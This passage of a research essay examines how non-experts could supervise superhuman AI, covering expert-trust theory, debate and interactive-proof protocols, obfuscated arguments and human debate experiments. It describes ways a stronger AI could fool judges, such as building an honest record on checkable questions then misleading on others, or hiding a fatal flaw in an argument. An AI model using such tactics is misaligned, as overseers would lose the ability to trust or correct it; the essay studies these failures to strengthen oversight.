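where X and Y stand for each expert's believing H. The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is a guru's blind follower, Y agrees whether or not the guru is right, and the second fraction equals one. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Y's agreement counts only if Y would be less likely to go along with X's mistakes.

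Suppose each expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and a novice starts out 50 percent confident in a claim. If one expert accepts it, her confidence should rise to 80 percent. If a second, independent expert also accepts it, her confidence should rise to 94 percent. But if the second expert accepts 95 percent of the first expert's true beliefs and 90 percent of the false ones, it should rise to only about 81 percent. Copies of one model may well resemble an expert who mostly agrees with the first, even when the first is wrong. Researchers can test this by counting how often one copy repeats another's errors on questions with known answers, though they would have to assume that the same rate holds on questions nobody can check.

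Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible reason to give followers some weight is that they may have chosen their guru sensibly, which would make their choice evidence of the guru's reliability. This would not help much with AI, because a copy of a model did not choose which model to copy.

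The third source, appraisal by other experts, is no longer available from humans once an AI surpasses the best of them. Goldman treats degrees and licences as another form of agreement, because an authority certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. Human examiners could therefore establish that an AI has reached their own level, but not that its answers remain good beyond it. AI systems could instead certify each other, with each one appraising a slightly stronger one. Goldman allows trust to spread in a similar way, from experts with proven records to the people they train. But if each appraisal has a 95 percent chance of being sound, independently of the others, a chain of ten has only about a 60 percent chance of being sound throughout.

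A novice can often find out something about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. An AI has no sponsor to look up. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, but they may not know what goals the training produced, and all copies may share the same bias. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to notice. Unlike a court, developers can put the same question to the same model many times with the incentive reversed, which works as long as the model does not recognise the test.

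Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They are also the evidence that carries over best to superhuman AI, because a novice can check a track record whether or not the expert is human. A claim that only experts can assess now may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repaired car starts. When there are many possible answers, as with the series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon, repeated success is very unlikely to be luck.

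A good record is limited evidence, though, even for questions of the same kind. Three hundred correct answers in a row are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of about 1 percent, which could be far too high if a single error would be catastrophic. A larger problem is that supervisors most need help with questions whose answers they will not learn in time. The record is evidence about those questions only if the system treats them the same way as questions supervisors can check. We usually assume that a mechanic who is honest about the engine is also honest about the brakes, but we know much more about mechanics than about superhuman AI.

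Researchers can set up their experiments so that judges have only the kinds of evidence they would have with a superhuman AI.

| Source of evidence | With a superhuman AI | How an experiment can reflect this |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Remain, but with fewer premises open to checking | Match the debaters' skill and include steps the judge cannot verify |
| Agreement | Changes, because copies may share errors | Offer second opinions from copies of the same model |
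| Appraisals | Disappear above the best human | Hide credentials and exclude guidance written by experts |
| Interests and biases | Change, because the goals are uncertain | Do not tell judges who has a reason to mislead them |
| Track record | Survives for checkable questions | Show the record on those, then score judges on different ones |

The last row would make a particularly useful test. The stronger party could build an honest record on questions the judge can check, then mislead her on the ones she can't. A judge who does well only against opponents who are equally honest on both is relying on a consistency that a superhuman AI may not have.

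### Fields where only an expert can recognise an expert

Track records help laypeople judge experts only where laypeople can recognize success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if ordinary adults can see whether its experts succeed, and "subtle" if they cannot. Axe-throwing is obvious, since anyone can hand a supposed expert an axe and see whether they hit the target. Aeronautical engineering is obvious as a whole because planes rarely crash, which gives laypeople a reason to trust its licences. Number theory is probably subtle, since Nguyen cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

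Laypeople can judge a subtle field by the results of an obvious field that relies on it. Nguyen cannot assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise an expert. Nguyen thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. He adds that some fields, such as high-end finance, may function like islands for a while because outsiders find their results so hard to check.

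By this test, some of a superhuman AI's work would be easier to supervise than the rest. People can check whether a new battery holds its charge, however strange the theory behind it. If it does, that supports the theory, just as working reactors support particle physics. Advice about how to govern a country over the next century has no comparable test that would give results in time. We can therefore learn little about a subtle field from an experiment in an obvious one, even if the proxy gap is the same size in both.

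People on an island can sometimes recognise an expert who knows more than they do. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral experts are useless because the people who need them cannot identify them. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice are already partial experts. He describes an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgments with new arguments. On reflection he usually finds these arguments better than his own, which gives him reason to think the adviser knows more than he does. A human expert could recognise a somewhat better AI in the same way, which gives some support to Cotra's assumption that nothing sudden happens just above the best human. But this works only while the expert can follow the AI's arguments well enough to see that they are good.

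Nguyen's main worry is about fields where people must choose advisers using the same judgment that the advisers are supposed to correct. Someone with a badly distorted moral sense will choose advisers who share the distortion, and their agreement will make him more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can arise without laziness or malice. Developers who train an AI on their own judgments in such a field run the same risk. If those judgments contain a systematic error, the AI may learn the error and then confirm it, and adding judges who make the same error would not help.

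### The business owner and the lawyer

When Cotra proposed sandwiching, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that society had already been attempting something very similar for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from a contract. To solve the sandwiching problem, they would have to produce a contract as good as one written by a business owner who was also a legal expert. Wentworth expected the owner with legal expertise to do much better in most cases. He said the same of product designers who cannot code and of customers who know nothing about mortgages, even when the salesman means well. He gave an 80 percent chance that nobody would solve the problem in a way that works across fields without major conceptual progress.

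One answer was that the business owner could study the relevant law for a year. That would close only a knowledge gap, and a year is too long to spend on a single contract. But a large team of AI copies, each working on a small part of the problem, might have the same effect. Critics replied that such a team would be more like a bureaucracy in which nobody thinks about anything for long, and that the approach works only if the problem can be split into small pieces.

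In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), he applied the objection to plans for having AI systems do alignment research. In the discussion that followed, Jonathan Paulson said that the objection proved far too much, since most white-collar work is done for people who could not do it themselves. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone alone, yet Apple sells them. Paulson argued that this is possible because checking work is often easier than doing it.

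Wentworth replied that when hiring an expert seems to succeed, usually the client could have done the work, the real aim is only to keep up appearances, or the client is buying a standard product, such as a simple will. He thought hiring experts works mainly because the work is partly standardised and other experts can tell when it is done badly. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least a vague idea of what should work. He expected trouble by default, though not always, and mediocre results more often than complete failure.

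If he is right, laypeople's everyday success with experts is weak evidence about how they would fare with superhuman AI. Clients do well partly because a profession vouches for their lawyers, and no human profession could do the same for a system that outperforms all its members. Laypeople's failures with experts are better evidence, though still imperfect, because lawyers charge by the hour, whereas an AI could spend weeks explaining a contract at little cost. The poor results of rushed clients may therefore understate how well a client with more time could do.

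DirectedEvolution, a commenter, argued instead that a client can hire experts for work she doesn't understand as long as the job is achievable, she can verify the result and she can offer a credible reward. President Kennedy could commission a moon landing without understanding rockets because it would be easy to tell whether astronauts had landed. Louis XV, despite his wealth, could not have bought a smallpox vaccine because no one at the time had a standard way to tell whether a treatment worked. This argument is close to Nguyen's distinction between obvious and subtle fields. Wentworth largely accepted DirectedEvolution's account but thought people get better at verification mainly by learning the subject themselves.

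Noticing a bad result is also easier than getting a good one. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple program to track customers. Simon Fischer pointed out that people can see that software is slow and buggy without knowing how to code, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell competent developers from incompetent ones, could not afford to keep paying for new attempts, and probably did not realise how much better the program could have been. A sandwiching experiment in which non-experts only have to reject bad work would not show how hard it is for them to get good work.

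Other replies concerned whether AI makes the client's position worse than it already is. Steven Byrnes observed that if people cannot recognise a good idea in alignment, research by humans will fail too. Vanessa Kosoy thought that understanding an idea must generally be easier than inventing it, since otherwise nobody who solved a hard problem could convince anyone else. She granted that an AI might deceive its clients, and that a system trained to explain itself well on familiar topics might not do so in alignment research. Holden Karnofsky argued that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, they would also be reasonably likely to succeed with many AIs of roughly human ability. His argument concerns a small gap in ability between humans and AI. Another commenter, aysja, doubted that a system could be capable enough to solve new scientific problems but unable to deceive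 the people checking its solutions.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that evaluation is a problem in automating many fields, so companies have a strong incentive to work on it. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, so a method reliable enough for them could still be too unreliable for supervising a superhuman AI.

### Concepts made to be taught

Human experts were once novices, and they learned most of their concepts from other people. Almost any idea in law or medicine can be explained in steps that start from ordinary language, because students have to learn it every year. A judge who does not know a term can ask what it means and expect a usable answer. Goldman distinguishes statements a novice does not understand from statements she understands but cannot assess. Good teaching between people can move many statements from the first group to the second.

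An AI may have developed its concepts only because they helped it perform well in training, so nobody has had to explain them. Researchers have tested on a small scale whether people can learn such concepts, by trying to teach strong chess players ideas found inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. Experiments with human experts do not test this, so their results may overstate how much of a superhuman AI's reasoning a judge could understand.

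A client may also misinterpret what an expert tells her because she knows too little, a problem Kosoy lists. People in the same profession have usually learned where confusion tends to arise, but a client and an AI might use the same word for different things without either noticing.

Past scientific breakthroughs can partly substitute for unfamiliar concepts. Dalcy, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, suggested training a model only on material from before a breakthrough, such as Claude Shannon's theory of information, and seeing whether it arrives at something equivalent. Scoring is easier because the evaluator already knows the answer. A sandwiching version could add judges who have never studied the theory and ask them to choose between the model's real discovery and a plausible dead end. Dalcy expected practical problems, including a shortage of good historical data. People can also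 still learn Shannon's theory from a textbook, but the model would at least have to explain it without relying on explanations teachers have written since.

### Medical and moral advice

Cotra's leading example is health advice, and people broadly agree on what that advice is for. One reader of her proposal pointed out that there is little dispute about how to judge medical advice or the terms in which to give it. A model would succeed by telling patients what a good doctor would tell them. The reader argued that moral questions are different because human experts disagree so much about them.

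This affects how researchers would score an experiment. Suppose that most of the non-experts oppose abortion and most of the chosen experts support a right to it. If the non-experts train a model that also opposes abortion, the researchers would count this as a failure of supervision, even if nobody had made a mistake. Nguyen cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath's observation that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam, which would let everyone agree on whose moral judgment is good. Without one, people who disagree about morality will also disagree about who counts as an expert.

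Medicine is a sensible place to start because researchers can at least tell whether a method worked. But a good result in medicine would show that non-experts can draw out knowledge when both sides share a vocabulary and a goal, not that they can supervise a system whose advice depends on contested values.

Wentworth thought that the values that matter most for safety are so obvious that people forget to mention them, and that contested moral questions were the wrong thing to worry about. Someone who asks for a design for a fusion power plant probably also wants it to be hard to turn into a bomb. Researchers can test for this kind of omission without settling any moral dispute, since experts who disagree about abortion would still agree that the power plant should not double as a weapon. They could give non-experts a task whose instructions leave out an important requirement, and see whether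 the non-experts notice that the model's design violates it.

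## What proofs about weak checkers say about the size of a gap

Computer scientists have proved that a weak checker, by choosing which questions to ask, can reliably test some claims made by a party with unlimited computing power. These proofs do not depend on the size of the gap between the two. If they applied to people supervising AI, we could learn about a very large gap from an experiment on a small one.

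### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. In a well-known example, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she will be right every time, but if they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

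The man ends up almost certain of a difference that he cannot see and could not be taught to see. Sharper eyes or a better mind would not help a dishonest friend fool him unless she could see behind his back. A procedure like this is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability.

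In the theory, the prover usually has unlimited computing power and the verifier is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, a computer can easily run 100³ steps, which is a million, but it has no hope of running 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits.

### A debate that narrows to one step

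Debate adds a second strong party who argues the other side. Irving and colleagues compared the questions a polynomial-time judge can settle with and without help from AIs. Alone, the judge can settle questions in the class P. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If two AIs take turns making statements, the judge can settle questions in PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer can settle using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

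The proof is short. By a textbook theorem, every yes-or-no question q in PSPACE has a matching formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1

that is true exactly when the answer is yes. Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is a check that takes polynomial time. Now treat the x's as statements in a debate. Alice, who argues for yes, chooses x₀, Bob replies with x₁, and so on. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening that can beat every reply. If it is false, Bob can defeat any opening. When both play perfectly, the one with the right answer wins, and the judge only has to compute H for the single debate that took place.

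One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this on that half until only one number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count |
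|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 primes | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 primes | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 primes | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 prime | 0 |
| 15 | Prime | Not prime |

The judge checks one addition per round and then notices that 15 is 3 times 5. For a range up to a trillion, the debate would take 40 rounds instead of four, even though the judge could never count the primes unaided.

Debates in ordinary language could narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI writing a large change to a program and another claiming that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

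The proof doesn't depend on how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. The judge would do the same work whether Alice were slightly better than the judge at arithmetic or a machine that had counted every prime below a trillion. If a theorem like this applied to human supervision, only the judge's competence at the last step would matter. An experiment with a small proxy gap would then be good evidence about a huge target gap, as long as both led to the same kind of last step. This would be a much stronger defence of sandwiching than Cotra's argument from small steps.

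Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", and many researchers expect the size of the gap to matter. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale and speed. That view is compatible with the theorem if the theorem's conditions become harder to meet as the AI improves. The theorem requires a judge who gets the last step right, a question that breaks into steps the judge can check, and an honest debater who can find the flaw in a false argument.

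### Knowledge that doesn't come in steps

Experts learn much of what they know by finding patterns in data rather than by step-by-step reasoning, a distinction Barnes and Christiano drew in *Debate update* (2020). A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may correctly recognise one at a glance without being able to list premises that would lead a layperson to the same diagnosis. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many more cases than those where they could, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step.

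Even when an argument breaks into steps, people may judge the steps badly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step that looks simple to the procedure's designer may be hard to assess without its context.

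Sandwiching experiments can study both problems, because human experts also rely on intuition and have to explain themselves to people who lack their concepts. A superhuman AI may rely on learned patterns much more than human experts do. If so, the share of its knowledge that can be broken into checkable steps would be smaller than the share measured with human experts.

### Obfuscated arguments

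In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the lie. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being mistaken.

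Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors efficiently. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factor below a number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to know roughly where a factor lies. If Alice keeps splitting the range, Bob has to guess each time which half contains the smaller factor. Reaching the factor would take about a thousand splits, and his chance of guessing even the first thirty correctly is about one in a billion.

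Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could not tell the false arguments from honest ones. They describe a general method for making such arguments, in which the dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would have about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then argues both that it is true and that it supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gained several false assumptions that make the wrong answer easy to defend.

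Honest arguments can also depend on many steps. Two of the honest arguments from the physics debates had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of each argument written out. At the last step, the two sides often disagreed very little, and the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. Barnes and Christiano estimated that the judge would often need to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The threshold for the last step can therefore be far above chance, which is 50 percent.

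The PSPACE theorem still holds, because it gives both debaters unlimited computing power, which would let an honest debater factor the number. But for debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only conclusions about questions in a class called MA. For these questions, the prover can write out a complete argument that a checker can test with the help of random choices. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE.

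The size of the gap therefore matters again, though indirectly. The important comparison is between how much computation an AI can do and how long an argument a person would need to check its answer. An AI whose concepts are very different from ours might reach an answer quickly but need an enormous argument to justify it in human terms. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, and the physics debates showed that people could exploit it in ordinary language. The debates are a good example of an experiment on a proxy gap finding a weakness that would also matter for the target gap.

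### Asking for probabilities

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, but that gives up the efficiency that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

In their protocol, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and they repeat this on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can judge. Alice earns points for errors and inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities, but only if she correctly says which way they are wrong.

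Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gets very little reward for an argument whose flaw she cannot locate.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice answers honestly and has a suitable way of splitting up the question, her expected payoff is at least

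1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors in the subclaims. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is also a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff at or below

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. When η is small enough, Alice can earn the full reward only by answering correctly.

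These formulas do not include the gap between the judge and the debaters, but Bob's computing power relative to Alice's matters. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the reward for honesty is 1/4,096, and η has to be smaller than that. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η², which is then more than 16 million. The bound also contains a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split. Bob may need much less computation in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

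The first part of the theorem also assumes that Alice can answer every subquestion in her own argument, which rules out knowledge she has only as an intuition about the whole. It further assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

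An argument is more fragile if all of its subclaims must be true. With q subclaims, ρ equals q, but the protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. Many mathematical proofs have this form, although a program can check them in full if someone writes them in a formal language. When Alice has no stable argument, she loses even if she is right. The protocol therefore fails safely, but it may reject many of the answers people would want a superhuman AI for.

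An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the error. The theorem does not show how many real questions have stable arguments. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the protocol as empirically untested and proposes trying it with human participants.

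### Errors that judges share

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof defines a correct answer by the human judgment at the end. If everyone shares a misconception, the protocol will reproduce it. People can share errors just as copies of one model can, but perhaps only on some questions.

Suppose each judge is wrong on 30 percent of questions with two possible answers. The table shows how often the majority of eleven judges is wrong, depending on how their errors are related.

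| How the judges err | One judge is wrong | The majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently on every question | 30% | 8% |
| All together on 20% of questions, independently on the rest | 30% | 20% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% |

Adding judges to the first group would push the error rate towards zero. In the second group it would never fall below 20 percent, because of the questions that everyone gets wrong. Testing judges one at a time cannot distinguish the three groups. Adding judges also helps only if they are better than chance. If each errs independently 60 percent of the time, the majority of eleven is wrong about 75 percent of the time.

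Correlated errors can make a panel of language models much less accurate. According to a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), K judges whose errors have an average correlation of r produce a vote with the same variance as K / (1 + (K − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, while independent errors would predict about 94 percent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even panels mixing models from different families did worse than independence would predict. People's errors may be less correlated, but researchers have to measure that.

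Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. More judges would clearly help with throughput, but they would help much less with a bias most people have or a question nobody in the group has the expertise to answer. UK AISI's agenda leaves open whether discussion, more time to reflect, or giving more weight to confident judges would help.

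*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), another proposal from UK AISI, allows for systematic errors directly. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human judge's answers, using a rule that covers at most that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors of that size.

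The difficulty is deciding which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards those questions. A survey of people's errors on ordinary questions would therefore give a misleadingly low figure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI systems do alignment research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

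A reader of the UK AISI proposal asked how anyone could measure ε, the allowance for human error, on questions with no known answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time sometimes give more accurate answers, which would reveal some of the errors in quick judgments. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This finds the largest allowance that still lets the system make useful progress, which may be smaller than the one developers need. The reader also pointed out that if ε is spread evenly over all possible questions, the answers relevant to any one debate are such a tiny fraction that Bob could overrule all of them within that allowance.

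### Accepting false claims and rejecting true ones

Zhang and colleagues apply interactive proofs to a person reviewing a single language model's answer, and they allow for mistakes by the reviewer. The reviewer asks for details and checks them one at a time. She accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails or she runs out of rounds.

Their two error bounds apply to the whole review. The probability of accepting a false claim must be at most δ, whatever strategy the model uses. The probability of accepting a true claim from an honest model must be at least 1 − γ. Each extra check makes the first bound easier to meet and the second harder, because it adds a chance to catch a false claim but also a chance to reject a true one by mistake.

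For example, suppose each check exposes a false claim at least 20 percent of the time, after allowing for the reviewer's own mistakes. Fourteen checks then reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to at most about 4 percent. If a true claim fails each check 1 percent of the time, because the model answers badly or the reviewer slips, it passes all fourteen and is accepted about 87 percent of the time. If it fails each check 5 percent of the time, it is accepted only about 49 percent of the time.

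In this theory the model can be arbitrarily powerful, but anyone applying it has to supply figures for how reliable a single check is. This is fairly easy for a conference schedule. If at least one of its J requirements conflicts with the records and the organiser picks a requirement at random, she has at least a 1/J chance of finding a conflict, and the model cannot influence her choice. A person's impression that an argument sounds right has no comparable figure, because a better persuader could make a false claim pass more often. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with language models playing both parts, so they did not measure how reliably people carry out the checks.

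### What experiments with non-experts can measure

Experiments with non-experts could supply some of these missing figures, but they would need to report more than the judges' overall accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.61 percent afterwards. The remaining errors could come from bad judgment at the last step, from honest debaters who failed to find a flaw, or from disputes that never narrowed to anything the judge could check. Each would violate a different condition of the theory.

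To separate them, researchers could have experts mark the final disputed claim in each debate, then measure how often non-expert judges get it wrong. Giving the same claims to several judges would show how much their errors overlap. Researchers could then use stronger debaters with the same judges. If the error rate on final claims stayed flat, that would support the idea that the size of the gap does not matter, at least over the range tested. If it rose, that would suggest that stronger debaters are finding questions that people judge badly. UK AISI also suggests making small changes to a debate's inputs to see whether the verdict changes, which would help show how often real arguments are stable.

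To apply these figures to superhuman AI, researchers have to assume that non-experts judging experts make errors similar to those of experts judging an AI. This is partly plausible, since both may trust a confident speaker too much or overlook what an argument leaves out. But a chemist would not misread the terms that confuse a layperson, so the non-expert's error rate may in some respects overstate the expert's. Experts may also make mistakes that non-experts don't, such as relying on a rule that has worked in every case they have seen but fails in a new one. Giving both groups the same final claims would show whether experts make fewer of the same errors or different ones.

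The measured rates could also be too optimistic. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding, and found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Soundness must also hold against every strategy a prover could use, whereas an experiment tests only the strategies its debaters try. This is another reason negative results carry over more easily than positive ones.

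## Experiments that create a gap by hiding information

The simplest way to make one person better informed than another is to let only one of them read something. In the best-known debate experiments, two debaters who have read a short story argue over a question about it, and the judge, who has not read it, picks an answer. This creates a pure information gap, which the judge could close by reading for about twenty minutes.

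### A story the judge has not read

The stories come from QuALITY, a dataset that Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues built to test reading comprehension. Most are science fiction of about 5,000 words, and each question has four possible answers. Pang's team had some people answer with unlimited time and others after 45 seconds with the text. Experimenters can therefore choose questions that careful readers get right and hurried readers usually get wrong. They keep only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

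One question is about what an alien ship that has captured some people mainly cares about. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that bounty hunters are never mentioned in the story.

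Such questions meet several of the conditions that Irving and Askell set for a good proxy task, including a known answer. Because the events are invented, the judge's general knowledge helps little.

### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for assigned answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of ten cents when they argued for the correct answer and a judge chose it, and fifty cents when they did the same with a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

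The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question and, unlike judges in later studies, could search the whole story. Depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, accuracy was 63 to 70 percent with the story alone, 72 to 74 percent with the extracts added, and 68 to 72 percent with both extracts and arguments added. The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

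The result might have been due to the writers not answering each other's arguments. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore had ten writers add a counter-argument to each argument. The 16 judges, chosen as the better half of a pilot group, now had up to five minutes per judgment. They chose the correct answer 74.8 percent of the time with extracts alone and 72.2 percent after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain if unsure, the figures were 66.7 and 64.7 percent. None of these differences was statistically significant. A study with so few judges could miss a small benefit, but the share of correct answers was slightly lower with arguments in every comparison.

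Bad writing doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. But they found that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were debatable even for someone who had read the story.

### Human debaters as stand-ins for AI

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters as a proxy for powerful future AI. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

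If p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate, the judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

A judge who prolonged the debate twice and ended 90 percent confident in an answer scored about −0.25 if that answer was right and about −3.4 if it was wrong. The scoring rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping once another round is unlikely to teach them much.

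The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a single participant defended the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to about 20 points, so debate probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The team also started the consultancies months after the debates, when the mix of participants had changed and everyone had more practice at debate. Adjusting for differences between judges left the result only just significant (p = 0.049).

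In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate helped because an opponent could quote that evidence. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40 percent of the time, and judges in consultancy scored so poorly on average that they would have done better by declaring the question 50–50 at the start. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so better debaters might have raised accuracy further.

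The team also tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in the debaters' role. Judges were right in 78 percent of its debates and 80 percent of its consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it defended the right one (74 percent).

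### Language models as debaters

A few months later, an experiment with stronger models gave a different result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had copies of GPT-4-Turbo debate each other for three rounds. For each turn, the model wrote sixteen arguments, and a second copy that couldn't see the story picked the most convincing one. A program checked the quotations against the text. Each debater had 150 words per round and each consultant had 300, so that judges read about the same amount either way.

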